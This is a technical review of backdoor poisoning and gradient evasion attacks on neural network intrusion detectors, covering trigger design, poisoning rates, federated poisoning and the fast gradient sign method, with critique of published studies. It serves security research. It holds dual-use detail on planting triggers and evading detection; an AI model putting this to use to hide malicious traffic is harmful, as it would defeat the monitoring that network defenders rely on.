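# Backdoor and gradient attacks on neural intrusion detectors, and evolutionary search as a defence

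## Neural intrusion detectors and the two points at which they can be attacked

An intrusion detection system (IDS) is software that watches network or host activity and raises an alert when that activity looks like an attack. Traditional systems compare traffic with signatures, which are patterns that experts derive from known attacks. Signatures cause few false alarms, but they miss new attacks and have to be kept up to date. In *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues (2024) give this trade-off as the main reason for the turn to machine learning. A learned detector is a model, often a neural network, that a training procedure adjusts on examples of benign and malicious traffic until it separates the two.

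An attacker can interfere with a neural intrusion detector during or after training. Altered training examples can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when traffic carries a chosen pattern. After training, small changes to malicious traffic can make the detector classify it as benign, and an attacker who has the network's weights can compute those changes from its gradients. Researchers have proposed hardening detectors against both attacks with genetic algorithms, which keep a population of candidate solutions, select the best by a score, and recombine and mutate them.

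### From packets to an alert

When a machine guesses passwords on a company's remote-login server, each guess crosses the network as a series of packets. Early network detectors read the contents of packets, but encryption now hides most of that content, and inspecting every packet takes a lot of computation. Many detectors therefore work from flows, which are summaries of individual network conversations (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2021, *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*). A program called a flow exporter groups the packets that share a source address, destination address, source port, destination port and transport protocol, and writes one record for the group. The usual fields are start time, duration, packet and byte counts, and the control flags that open and close a connection (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025, *Network Intrusion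 Datasets*). CICFlowMeter, an exporter popular in research, computes about 80 fields.

The record then has to become a list of comparable numbers. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, gives a recent worked example. Zaro dropped the addresses, ports and timestamps, which could let a model memorise who the attacker was, and kept 82 numeric features. Their raw sizes differ enormously (a byte count can run to millions while a flag count stays at one or two), so the next step rescales them. If $r_j$ is the raw value of feature $j$, the neural networks in this study received

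$$x_j = \frac{\operatorname{sign}(r_j)\,\ln(1+|r_j|) - \mu_j}{\sigma_j},$$

where $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of the logged feature. Suppose a flow contains 1,000 packets, and the logged packet count has mean 4 and standard deviation 1.5. Then $\ln 1001 \approx 6.91$, and the network receives 1.94: about two standard deviations above average. Zaro computed $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ on the training flows alone. That detail matters, because statistics taken over training and test data together leak information about the test, one of the flaws that inflate published results according to El Mahdaouy, Oualil and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection*.

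The flow is now a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers, and the space of all such vectors is the feature space. The simplest neural detector is a feed-forward network, or multilayer perceptron, the design that *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems* (2019) tested on two of the benchmarks below. It passes $x$ through a stack of layers:

$$h^{(0)} = x, \qquad h^{(k)} = \phi\!\left(W^{(k)}h^{(k-1)} + b^{(k)}\right), \qquad f_\theta(x) = s\!\left(w^\top h^{(K)} + c\right).$$

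Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, adds offsets, and applies a nonlinear function $\phi$, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The last step converts the result to a score between 0 and 1 with $s(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. The symbol $\theta$ stands for all the weights and offsets.

The detector raises an alert when its score $f_\theta(x)$ is at least the threshold $\tau$. Zaro set $\tau$ so that 1% of a held-out set of benign flows scored above it. With the same threshold, the false-alarm rate rose to between 1.4% and 1.6% on benign flows from later in the same recordings.

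This design scores each flow alone, but password guessing shows up mostly through repetition, since a single wrong password looks much like a typing mistake. El Mahdaouy and colleagues review detectors that take sequences or graphs of flows as input for this reason, but note that most studies still classify flows one by one.

### What training minimises

Training needs a set of labelled flows $D = \{(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)\}$, with $y_i = 1$ for malicious and $y_i = 0$ for benign. It looks for the parameters with the smallest average loss:

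$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta L(\theta; D), \qquad L(\theta; D) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big).$$

The usual loss for two classes is cross-entropy, $\ell(p,y) = -y\ln p - (1-y)\ln(1-p)$. A malicious flow adds 0.105 to the sum if its score is 0.9 and 2.303 if its score is 0.1, so confident mistakes dominate. An optimiser repeatedly computes the gradient of $L$ with respect to $\theta$ and moves $\theta$ a small step downhill. Zaro's neural models were trained for ten passes over the data, with extra weight on the rarer class.

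This objective does not reward good performance on flows unlike those in $D$. When Zaro removed every password-guessing flow from training, a small convolutional network (which slides the same small filters along the feature list) caught none at test time, although it had caught 99.9% of attack flows when their families were in the training set.

The formula shows both points of attack. In data poisoning, the attacker changes some of the pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, so the minimisation still runs correctly but ends at a different $\theta^*$. In an evasion attack, $\theta^*$ stays fixed and the attacker replaces a malicious input $x$ with a nearby $x'$ for which $f_{\theta^*}(x') < \tau$. Gradient attacks exploit the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which can be computed with the same calculus as the gradient with respect to the weights. A backdoor needs both points of attack, because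 the attacker puts a trigger pattern into training flows and later into the traffic to be hidden. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data.

### What attackers know and control

Apruzzese and colleagues divide an attacker's power over a network detector into five parts: access to the training data, knowledge of the features, knowledge of the trained model, feedback from its output, and whether the attacker changes real traffic or only the numbers computed from it. The common labels for attackers each describe a combination of these.

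A white-box attacker knows the structure and weights of $f_\theta$ and can compute its gradients. In practice this would be an insider, or an intruder who has copied the model from the server of an organisation that runs its own detector. Apruzzese and colleagues consider such an attack unlikely, since few machines can reach the detector and an intruder with that much control usually has simpler ways to avoid an alert. The white-box case is still a useful stress test, because a detector that withstands an attacker with full knowledge should also withstand one with less.

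A black-box attacker lacks the model's weights and can at most send inputs and observe outputs. The outputs are hard to observe because alerts go to the defender's console. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how a skilled and motivated attacker could buy the commercial product that the target uses and probe a copy in a private laboratory. Without any feedback, the attacker can train a substitute model on similar data, find changes that fool it, and hope that the same changes fool the real detector. *Explainable and Transferable Adversarial Attack for ML-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (2024) assumes an attacker of this kind, who knows part of the training data and part of the feature set.

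A poisoning attacker can add to or change the training data but may know nothing about the model. Goldschmidt and Chudá note that researchers share intrusion data through general repositories such as Kaggle and Zenodo, where uploads are unrestricted. Someone could, hypothetically, post a "cleaned" copy of a popular benchmark with a few thousand altered flows for others to train on. Apruzzese and colleagues discuss a detector that its owner retrains on live traffic, which lets an intruder already inside the network feed it chosen flows. They doubt this attack would work, because the intruder cannot check which flows end up in the training set. They are more worried about a compromised vendor, whose tampered data would reach every customer at once. Overall, they judge poisoning to be very damaging but preventable if defenders guard the training set, and evasion to be less damaging but harder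 to prevent.

In their ranking, the most realistic evasion attacker modifies actual traffic with partial knowledge of the features, no feedback and no access to training data. Most experiments give the attacker more advantages. Many let the attacker edit the feature vector directly, which can produce vectors that don't correspond to any traffic a machine could send.

### The benchmark datasets

Four public datasets recur in this research, all of them recorded in test networks and not in working ones.

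NSL-KDD is a de-duplicated version of a 1999 competition set derived from a 1998 simulation of a US Air Force base. Goldschmidt and Chudá report that many studies still use this family of data, although the field no longer recommends it because of its age and many known artefacts. UNSW-NB15, from 2015, holds about 2.5 million flows with nine kinds of attack. Its documentation barely describes how the attacks were generated, and later analysis found wrong labels and little variety. CIC-IDS2017 covers five working days on a small network and was damaged by errors in the CICFlowMeter tool. *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) lists wrongly ended connections, miscalculated features and wrong labels, and *Binary and Multiclass Cyberattack Classification on GeNIS Dataset* (2025) adds that one of the denial-of-service attacks was implemented incorrectly. CSE-CIC-IDS2018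 used the same tool on a larger cloud network, and some of its attacks failed. *NetSentry* (2022) found that its flows labelled as password guessing over FTP, a file-transfer protocol, contain only packets that open and abort connections, so no guess can have taken place.

CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 both have corrected versions that differ greatly from the originals. According to Goldschmidt and Chudá, a repaired exporter extracts 63.2 million flows from the CSE-CIC-IDS2018 recordings, compared with 16.2 million in the first release. Zaro still had to delete 384,774 of the 2,099,971 flows in the corrected CIC-IDS2017. Nearly all were exact duplicates, which would have put identical flows in both the training and test sets. Goldschmidt and Chudá also surveyed 45 papers published at leading security conferences between 2020 and 2023. CIC-IDS2017 was the most popular public dataset, appearing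 in 29% of the papers, and most of those used the uncorrected version.

Attacks also make up a much larger share of these datasets than of real traffic, which changes what the usual scores mean. Malicious records are 48% of NSL-KDD and 20% of CIC-IDS2017 by the counts in *What Does Normal Even Mean?* (2025), and 12.65% of UNSW-NB15 according to *Benchmarking the Benchmark* (2021).

### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

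Suppose 1,000,000 flows cross a network and 1,000 of them are malicious. The detector catches 99% of the malicious flows and wrongly flags 1% of the benign ones.

| | Malicious flows | Benign flows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 990 | 9,990 | 10,980 |
| No alert | 10 | 989,010 | 989,020 |

Recall, also called the detection rate, is the share of malicious flows that raise an alert, here 990 of 1,000. The false-positive rate is the share of benign flows that raise an alert, here 9,990 of 999,000. Precision is the share of alerts that are genuine, in this case 990 of 10,980, or about 9%, so an analyst would find about ten false alerts for every real one. Accuracy, the share of all flows that the detector classifies correctly, is 99.0%. A program that labels every flow benign would have an accuracy of 99.9% but would detect no malicious flows.

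This is the base-rate fallacy, which Stefan Axelsson applied to intrusion detection in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues that the field still has no clear idea of how low a false-alarm rate must be. For half the alerts to be genuine in this example, the false-positive rate would have to drop to about 0.1%. Without that reduction, the detector would still have a precision of 96% on a test set with the class mix of CIC-IDS2017. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision and recall for rare classes, but warns that both can mislead when the test set contains too many attacks.

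Clean accuracy is the detector's accuracy on unaltered test flows, and accuracy under attack is its accuracy after the attacker has altered the malicious ones. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of altered malicious flows that the detector classifies as benign, which equals one minus its recall on those flows. ASR needs clean recall beside it, because a detector that misses 10% of unaltered malicious flows has an ASR of 10% before the attacker does anything. A backdoor attacker also needs clean accuracy to stay high, because a detector that failed on ordinary traffic would attract attention.

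Accuracy under attack also has the base-rate problem, because it depends on the share of malicious flows in the test set. If an attacker in the million-flow example evades detection with every malicious flow, the ASR is 100%, but accuracy falls only from 99.0% to 98.9%. On a test set split evenly between the classes, the same attack would cut accuracy from 99% to 49.5%. Two papers can report very different drops for the same attack on the same detector, so recall under attack or ASR at a stated false-positive rate is a safer basis for comparison.

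Zaro reports that the convolutional network had a clean recall of 99.9% at the 1% threshold. When the attacker could roughly double a typical feature, the strongest attack reduced recall to 90.9%. When the allowed change was about fivefold, white-box gradient attacks reduced it to 22.0%, an attack success rate of 78%, while random changes of the same size left it at 96.7%. These figures come from a random split, which can put flows from one attack session into both training and test data. When Zaro trained on the earlier flows and tested on the later ones, clean recall dropped to 96.2%, and recall under the strongest attack at the smaller change dropped from 90.9% to 80.3%.

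## Backdoors planted through poisoned training data

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced backdoor attacks on modern neural networks. It studied image recognition, where many users pay a third party to train their networks. A user can reject a network that has low accuracy on labelled images the trainer never saw, so a dishonest trainer has to deliver one that does well on ordinary images and fails only on images that carry a trigger. In one experiment, the backdoored network classified stop signs with a sticker on them as speed-limit signs, while its accuracy on clean images dropped by less than 1%. Gu and colleagues then retrained the network to recognise Swedish signs instead of American ones, and the trigger still reduced its accuracy by 25% on average.

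A dishonest trainer can change anything about the training, including the final weights. In most attacks on intrusion detectors, the attacker only alters some of the training data, and the victim trains the network honestly.

### What counts as a backdoor

Let $T$ be the function that writes the trigger into a flow. The attacker takes a set $P$ of malicious training flows, changes each pair $(x_i, 1)$ to $(T(x_i), 0)$, and leaves the rest of $D$ as it was. With $|P|$ poisoned flows among $n$, the poisoning rate is $p = |P|/n$. The victim then minimises

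$$L(\theta; D_P) = \frac{1}{n}\left[\sum_{i \notin P} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) + \sum_{i \in P} \ell\big(f_\theta(T(x_i)), 0\big)\right].$$

Let $\theta_P$ be the parameters that this training produces, and $\theta^*$ the ones that honest data would have produced. On unaltered flows, the detector with $\theta_P$ has to be about as accurate as the one with $\theta^*$. On malicious flows, the trigger has to change the result:

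$$f_{\theta_P}(T(x)) < \tau \quad\text{while}\quad f_{\theta^*}(T(x)) \ge \tau.$$

The definition of a backdoor in *BadNets* requires a triggered input to get a different answer from the backdoored network than from an honestly trained one. If the trigger also fools the honestly trained detector, the attacker has found an evasion attack that needs no poisoning. Experimenters can check this by running an unpoisoned detector on the same triggered flows, but several of the experiments below lack this control.

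A trigger can replace feature values or add to them. If $S$ is the set of trigger features, a replacement trigger sets $T(x)_j = v_j$ for every $j$ in $S$, while an addition trigger sets $T(x)_j = x_j + \delta_j$. Replacement gives all poisoned flows identical values in $S$, which makes the pattern easy to learn but also easy to find, because a histogram of the feature would have a spike. Addition keeps the natural variation between flows, but the shifted values may also occur in ordinary flows. Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, try both kinds when they search a suspect detector for triggers. They also try values drawn at random from benign flows, since an attacker might imitate those.

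Attackers also differ in their control over labels. The formula above describes flipped-label poisoning, in which malicious flows with the trigger get the label "benign". This requires a way to set labels, for example by infiltrating or bribing a company that labels data for others, according to *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026). In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger to benign flows and the labels stay correct.

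### Why a network learns the trigger

Gu and colleagues explain the attack with two imaginary networks that examine the same input. One classifies it normally and the other only detects the trigger. A final layer outputs the attacker's chosen answer whenever the trigger is present. A real attacker can't add a second network because the user fixes the architecture, so the weights of the single network have to perform both tasks.

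Minimising the loss pushes a detector to associate the trigger with the label "benign". Suppose a detector already works well and meets a malicious flow that has the trigger and is labelled "benign". Its final weighted sum might be $u = 4.6$, which gives a score of 0.99 and a loss of $-\ln 0.01 \approx 4.6$. The trigger feature $x_t$ is close to 0 in ordinary flows and equals 15 in triggered ones. A single hidden unit that computes $\max(0, x_t - 5)$, with a weight of $-2$ in the final sum, contributes nothing for ordinary flows. For the triggered flow it subtracts 20, so both the score and the loss drop to almost 0. Training could also reduce the loss by fitting each poisoned flow separately, but one adjustment for the shared trigger reduces it for all of them.

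With 500 poisoned flows among 10 million, that adjustment lowers the average loss by only $500 \times 4.6 / 10{,}000{,}000 = 0.00023$. The detector can still learn it, because a well-trained detector has little loss left to reduce on clean flows and the adjustment doesn't raise their loss. But if ordinary malicious flows often have the trigger value too, the adjustment would misclassify them, and their loss would push the weight back up.

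### A trigger in the time-to-live field

In *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems*, Bachl, Hartl and colleagues looked for a pattern that clean traffic almost never contains. They chose variation in the time-to-live (TTL) value, a counter in every packet's header. Each router on the path lowers the counter by one and discards the packet when it reaches zero. The packets of one benign flow normally have the same TTL. Only 965 of more than 2.3 million flows in CIC-IDS2017 showed any variation, and only 7 of more than 2 million in UNSW-NB15.

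The trigger changes the TTL of a flow's first packet by one. In a flow of $m$ packets, this gives the TTL a standard deviation of $\sqrt{m-1}/m$, or 0.3 for ten packets and about 0.1 for a hundred. Rescaling the features can enlarge these small values. If the 965 unusual flows in CIC-IDS2017 all had a deviation of 1 and the rest had 0, the feature would have a standard deviation of about 0.02 across the dataset. Dividing by that standard deviation would turn a trigger of 0.3 into a network input of roughly 15. The poisoned flows themselves would reduce this figure somewhat, but a nearly constant feature would still be a very good place for a trigger.

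The neural detector had five layers of 512 neurons. On unaltered flows, the backdoored version reached 98.9% accuracy and 82.9% recall on UNSW-NB15, and 99.8% accuracy and 99.2% recall on CIC-IDS2017. Bachl and colleagues judged these scores to be normal by comparing them with earlier published results. Adding the trigger raised the share of missed attacks from 17.1% to 99.8% on UNSW-NB15 and from 0.8% to 100% on CIC-IDS2017. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was just as vulnerable.

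The researchers had added TTL statistics to an existing feature set because these seemed like a good way to carry a backdoor. The experiment showed that changing the TTL field by one can be enough to trigger the backdoor when the detector's features include TTL. A detector without those features can't respond to this trigger, and many flow records leave TTL out.

### How few poisoned flows are enough

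Spelter and colleagues measured how the poisoning rate affects the attack. They trained a network with five hidden layers, narrowing from 512 neurons to 32, to assign each flow in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 to a class such as benign, botnet or brute force (password guessing). They used 80% of the data for training and the rest for testing, and poisoned between 0.0005% and 1% of the training data.

The paper's abstract reports that poisoning as little as 0.001% of the training data can plant a backdoor with a high success rate. The detailed results for the brute-force class are less dramatic at that rate. The middle column below converts the poisoning rates into numbers of flows for a hypothetical training set of 10 million flows.

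| Poisoning rate | Poisoned flows in 10 million | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 100 | 0.28 |
| 0.002% | 200 | 0.79 |
| 0.005% | 500 | 1.00 |

At 0.001% the trigger failed on nearly three quarters of the brute-force flows, so 0.005% is a safer estimate of what a reliable backdoor needs in this class. That is still so little that someone who inspected 1,000 random rows of the 10 million would have only about a 5% chance of seeing any of the 500 poisoned flows. Measuring accuracy on clean data would not reveal them either, because it stayed at about 0.97 in the experiments with two trigger features.

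Success depended heavily on the choice of feature. Spelter and colleagues averaged the success rate over four kinds of attack and found that timing features, such as the total time between packets in one direction and the longest gap in the flow, came close to the maximum at very low poisoning rates. Features based on packet rate, such as packets per second, needed far more poisoned data. Timing is also practical for attackers to use. According to *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026), an attacker controls the gaps directly by sending packets faster or slower, and small changes don't affect volumes or flags.

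Some of this advantage may not come from the poison. In one test, Spelter and colleagues poisoned a detector through a packet-rate feature and then searched all its features for changes that made attacks look benign. A fairly small change to any one of four unpoisoned timing features fooled the detector on at least 80% of samples. The researchers note that clean detectors are also often very sensitive to some features. A timing trigger's high success rate can therefore be partly due to evasion. This objection applies less to the brute-force results, because their success rate rises from 0.28 to 1.00 as the amount of poison grows.

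Poisoning two features together made the backdoor stronger. With flow duration and total forward gap time, the success rate reached 0.8 for brute force at a poisoning rate of 0.002%, and 1.0 for botnet and distributed denial-of-service traffic at 0.005%. The brute-force result is hardly better than the 0.79 in the table. The gain is clearer for two packet-rate features, which were weak triggers individually but together had an average success rate close to 1.0 even at the lowest poisoning rates tested. A possible reason is that the two packet rates rise and fall together in ordinary traffic, so a trigger that sets both can produce a combination that clean flows never have. It is unclear whether a real machine could send such a flow.

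These results all come from one dataset and one family of networks. If Spelter and colleagues kept the mislabelled FTP flows that *NetSentry* found in this dataset, part of their brute-force class consists of very similar failed connections, which could make that class an unusually easy target.

### When the trigger has to survive feature extraction

Spelter and colleagues wrote their triggers into the table of features. An attacker who supplies recorded traffic has to change packets, and a program that the attacker doesn't control then turns the packets into features. Chathoth and Lee (2025), in *PCAP-Backdoor*, built an attack for this situation and tested it on detectors for industrial control systems and internet-connected devices. (PCAP is the usual file format for captured packets.)

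The trigger is a short burst of extra packets in a device's normal traffic. The feature extractor computes 115 statistics, such as the mean and spread of traffic from each sender, and the burst shifts many of them. The size of each shift depends on the surrounding traffic, so the network receives a range of values instead of one fixed pattern. The burst also has to look like legitimate protocol behaviour, because standard packet-analysis tools issue warnings about inconsistent connections.

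The attacker in this study controls only one device, does not know the network's architecture, and contributes only benign traffic with correct labels. The victim collects the attack samples from a trusted source. Chathoth and Lee then added the burst to attack traffic and counted how often the detector classified that traffic as benign. When 2% of the training data came from the poisoned recording, the success rate was 0.98 for a flood of commands in an industrial protocol, 0.92 for fuzzing (sending malformed input to find flaws), and 0.78 for an attack that intercepts communication between two machines, but only 0.39 for traffic from the Mirai botnet. Chathoth and Lee suggest that the Mirai rate was low because each device contributed too few packets to that part of the data, and they raised it by shortening the delay between trigger packets. Longer bursts also helped, presumably because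 they move the statistics further.

They compare these results with plain label flipping, where the attacker relabels malicious samples as benign and uses no trigger. The attacker had to flip between 15% and 80% of the labels to make the detector miss all the attack samples. This is a weak baseline because label flipping has to disable detection of a whole attack type, and a victim would probably notice the missing alerts. Their results table lacks a more useful comparison, an unpoisoned detector tested on the same triggered traffic. Extra packets change the statistics of an attack, so some of the triggered attacks might have evaded the detector without any poisoning.

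### Poisoning with correct labels

Clean-label attacks give the network a weaker training signal to learn the trigger than flipped-label attacks do. A working detector already gives a low score to a benign flow that contains the trigger and is labelled "benign", so the loss on that flow is small whether or not the network uses the trigger.

*Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (Severi, Boboila and colleagues, 2023) describes a working trigger for detectors that classify groups of connections made by one machine to one port within 30 seconds. The attacker can add connections to a group but can't remove or change existing ones. The attacker first identifies the eight features that matter most to the classification and picks values for them near the top of the range found in malicious traffic. The next step is to find a real malicious group with similar values and extract the run of connections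 that produces them. The attacker then repeats these connections, which form the trigger, on a machine whose traffic will be labelled "benign".

The added connections probably create the missing training pressure. They make a benign group look partly malicious, which raises its loss, and the network can lower the loss by learning that this particular combination is benign. Plain evasion is also an unlikely explanation, because a clean detector should score a group with such connections as more malicious. Severi and colleagues computed success rates only on samples that a clean detector had classified correctly before they added the trigger.

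In tests on recordings of the Neris botnet, the attack succeeded on up to 70% of samples against a detector made of boosted decision trees, at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. The success rate reached 95% when the poisoning rate was 1%. On clean data, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, changed by less than 0.037 on average. The attacker doesn't need to query the victim's model, because choosing the features with a decision tree trained on the attacker's own data worked at least as well on average as choosing them through queries.

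A feed-forward neural network was harder to fool than the trees. The full trigger succeeded on about 70% of samples, and a shortened version on about 40%. Severi and colleagues also generated triggers with a statistical model of normal connections, so that the features irrelevant to the attack had ordinary values. These triggers were smaller than the full trigger and still succeeded on more than 70% of samples.

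The attack became much weaker when Severi and colleagues changed how the detector represents traffic. In this variant, an autoencoder, a network that learns without labels to compress and reconstruct its input, turned blocks of 100 connections into features for the neural classifier. The attack's success rate was 6.6% at a poisoning rate of 1% and 63.4% at 10%, even though the trigger now filled half of each block. They had expected the attack to lose some effectiveness because the autoencoder is trained to reconstruct its input, not to separate the classes.

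Clean-label attacks with realistic traffic needed a poisoning rate roughly a hundred times the 0.005% that sufficed for Spelter and colleagues. The comparison is loose because the studies used different data, and one counted flows while the other counted groups of connections. A low rate can also mean very few samples. In one of the smaller datasets that Severi and colleagues used, 0.1% of the training set was a single sample.

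### Triggers computed for each flow

A fixed trigger can fail if the defender cuts a long flow into segments, because the segment that reaches the detector may not contain the trigger. It also gives the defender one common pattern to search for. *TrojanFlow* (Ning, Xin and Wu, 2022) avoids both problems by computing a different trigger for every flow. It returns to the threat model of *BadNets*, in which the attacker trains the whole network and gives it to the victim.

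The classifier $C$ receives the sizes of up to 256 consecutive packets. A second network, the generator $G$, looks at the current flow $x$ and the preceding one $x^-$, and computes how many bytes to add to each packet:

$$m = \max\big(0, \operatorname{round}(G(x^-, x))\big), \qquad x' = x + m.$$

The rounding is needed because packets have whole numbers of bytes. The minimum of zero prevents the trigger from removing data, and a cap on $x'$ keeps packets within the size the network allows. Training alternates between the classifier and the generator. The classifier learns to give clean flows their true class and triggered flows the attacker's class, and the generator learns to make that easier while keeping $m$ small. The generator's loss is the classifier's loss plus $\lambda \lVert m \rVert_2$, where $\lambda$ controls how heavily larger triggers are penalised. Ning and colleagues poisoned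 20% of the samples outside the target class. They also cut random segments from the flows during training, so the trigger had to work in any segment.

The resulting trigger adds at most one byte to each packet. The table compares it with two fixed triggers on the task of recognising which of ten applications produced a flow. Each cell in the middle columns gives accuracy on clean flows, then attack success rate.

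| Trigger | Convolutional network | Recurrent network | Added traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed for each flow | 97.6% / 99.6% | 98.3% / 99.8% | 0.02% |
| Sine wave over the flow | 94.7% / 62.1% | 91.8% / 55.5% | 40.6% |
| Spike at the end of the flow | 96.6% / 12.2% | 95.2% / 11.8% | 9.2% |

The network can learn different labels for two flows only a few bytes apart, and a plot of the classifier's internal representations in *TrojanFlow* offers an explanation. The poisoned flows form a tight cluster, well separated from the clean ones, whereas flows with fixed triggers are scattered among clean flows. Joint training lets the classifier become extremely sensitive to exactly the changes that the generator makes.

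The spike does poorly largely because it sits at the end of the flow, which random segments often exclude. The method's advantage over a fixed trigger that covers the whole flow, such as the sine wave, is smaller but still large. The experiments classify applications and encrypted VPN traffic, not attacks. For the packet-size classifiers, all six published success rates are identical to the decimal across the two tasks. This looks like a copying error, so the VPN figures deserve little weight. An attacker who controls only the data could not use the method as described, because it requires control of the classifier's training.

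### Backdoors in federated training

Organisations are often reluctant to share network traffic, which can reveal their weaknesses. In federated learning they train a detector together without pooling the data. A server sends the current parameters $\theta_t$ to $k$ participants, called clients. Each client trains on its own flows and returns a change $\Delta_i$, and in the simplest version the server averages the changes:

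$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \Delta_i.$$

This repeats for many rounds. The server never sees the training flows, so it can't inspect them for poison, and any client can use false labels. But averaging dilutes a malicious client's contribution.

Merzouk (2024), in *A Landscape of Adversarial Threats to Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection*, examined how much it matters which feature carries the trigger, how many features do, how many clients take part, and how many of them are malicious. Merzouk split UNSW-NB15 into 1,000 portions of 82 flows, trained a small network for 100 rounds, and repeated each setting 100 times. Malicious clients set the trigger feature to its highest value and labelled the flows benign.

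With one malicious client among ten, the backdoor's success rate ranged from 17.3% to 99.99%, depending on the feature used as the trigger. The strongest trigger was a particular value of the connection state. But adding this value to attack flows also fooled an unpoisoned detector more than 64% of the time, so poisoning accounts for only about 36 percentage points of the 99.99%.

The weakest trigger was the source's TTL value, although variation in the TTL had worked almost perfectly for Bachl and colleagues on the same dataset, UNSW-NB15. The clean data probably explain the difference. Bachl and colleagues found that attack and benign flows have different typical TTL values because of how the dataset's creators built it. If high values are common among attacks, the clean clients' flows contradict the poisoned ones. TTL variation within a flow is almost absent from clean data, so little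 there contradicts that trigger.

An attacker who can't use a strong feature can combine weak ones. Merzouk raised the success rate from 38% with one weak feature to 99% by adding five others. The total number of clients made little difference when the share of malicious clients stayed the same. With 10% malicious clients, the success rate was 63% among 20 clients and 65% among 500. With 20% it was between 96% and nearly 100%, and from 30% upwards it always exceeded 99%.

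These shares are thousands of times higher than Spelter's 0.005%, but the numbers of flows are not, since a single malicious client in this study holds only 82. The attack was also less stealthy than attacks on centrally trained detectors. One malicious client in ten reduced clean accuracy from 83.2% to 81.0% on average, and a malicious share of 40% reduced it by 3.8 to 6.2 points. Merzouk points out that such drops could serve as a warning if the server monitors accuracy.

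A backdoor's success also depends on the size of its trigger. In *When Does Trust Help?*, Tusar and Sazid (2026) varied the trigger size in a federated detector whose clients held dissimilar data. A trigger of magnitude 0.5 succeeded on 40% of flows without a defence and 10% with a defence called RepGuard. At magnitude 2, the success rate was close to 100% despite the defences.

Nazzal, Aljaafari and colleagues (2023), in *Genetic Algorithm-Based Dynamic Backdoor Attack on Federated Learning-Based Network Traffic Classification*, left the choice of trigger to a genetic algorithm. Each candidate in the population is a list of positions in the feature vector and the values to write there. The algorithm ranks the candidates by the fitness function

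$$\text{fitness} = \text{ASR} - \gamma \cdot \text{CAD},$$

where CAD is the drop in accuracy on clean data and $\gamma$ sets how much the attacker cares about it. Suppose one trigger has an ASR of 0.99 and costs 0.04 in accuracy, while another has an ASR of 0.97 and costs 0.01. With $\gamma = 1$ the second trigger wins, by 0.96 to 0.95. With $\gamma = 0.25$ the first wins, by 0.98 to about 0.97. Taken literally, the formula requires a backdoored model for every candidate, which makes the search expensive. Each malicious client runs the search on its own data and poisons at most half of it, so different clients can end up with different triggers.

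Nazzal and colleagues tested the attack on a traffic dataset with 216 features, one attack class and several classes of ordinary traffic. With central training, the attack had a success rate of 99% to 100% on three recurrent networks, whose clean accuracy was 93.2% to 95.8%. With federated training, the success rate averaged 99.98% in the round of the attack and was still 98.2% two rounds later. The malicious share in these experiments is unclear because the text gives 10%, while the captions of the result plots give 20% and 50%.

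The study does not compare its triggers with random or hand-picked ones, so it does not show how much the evolutionary search contributed. Merzouk's simple triggers, which just use a feature's highest value, also exceeded 96% once a fifth of the clients were malicious. A search would be most useful where simple triggers work poorly, for example with few malicious clients or a strict limit on lost accuracy, but Nazzal and colleagues did not test whether it beats simple triggers in those conditions.

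## Gradient attacks on a trained detector

Unlike a backdoor, a gradient attack works on a detector trained on clean data. It needs no trigger, but the attacker has to compute a new change to each malicious flow.

### The attacker's optimisation problem

With the parameters $\theta$ fixed, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$ to one malicious flow $x$ that makes its loss large:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,1\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon.$$

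The loss on a malicious flow is $-\ln f_\theta$, so it grows as the score falls. Without the limit $\varepsilon$, the attacker could replace the flow with a benign one, which would not harm the target.

Several norms can measure the size of $\delta$. $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any feature, and $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$ is the straight-line distance between the old and new flows. $\lVert\delta\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute changes to all features, and $\lVert\delta\rVert_0$ counts how many features changed.

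Let $u(x)$ be the logit, the detector's final weighted sum before the function $s$ turns it into a score. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is then

$$\nabla_x \ell = \big(f_\theta(x)-1\big)\,\nabla_x u(x).$$

The factor in front is negative, so raising the loss means lowering the logit. The attacker can compute this gradient with one forward and one backward pass through the network.

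### One large step: the fast gradient sign method

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) for images in 2014. It moves every feature by the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x),1)\big).$$

The fast gradient sign method requires one gradient computation per flow. If the logit were linear in the input, no other change with $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon$ would raise the loss more.

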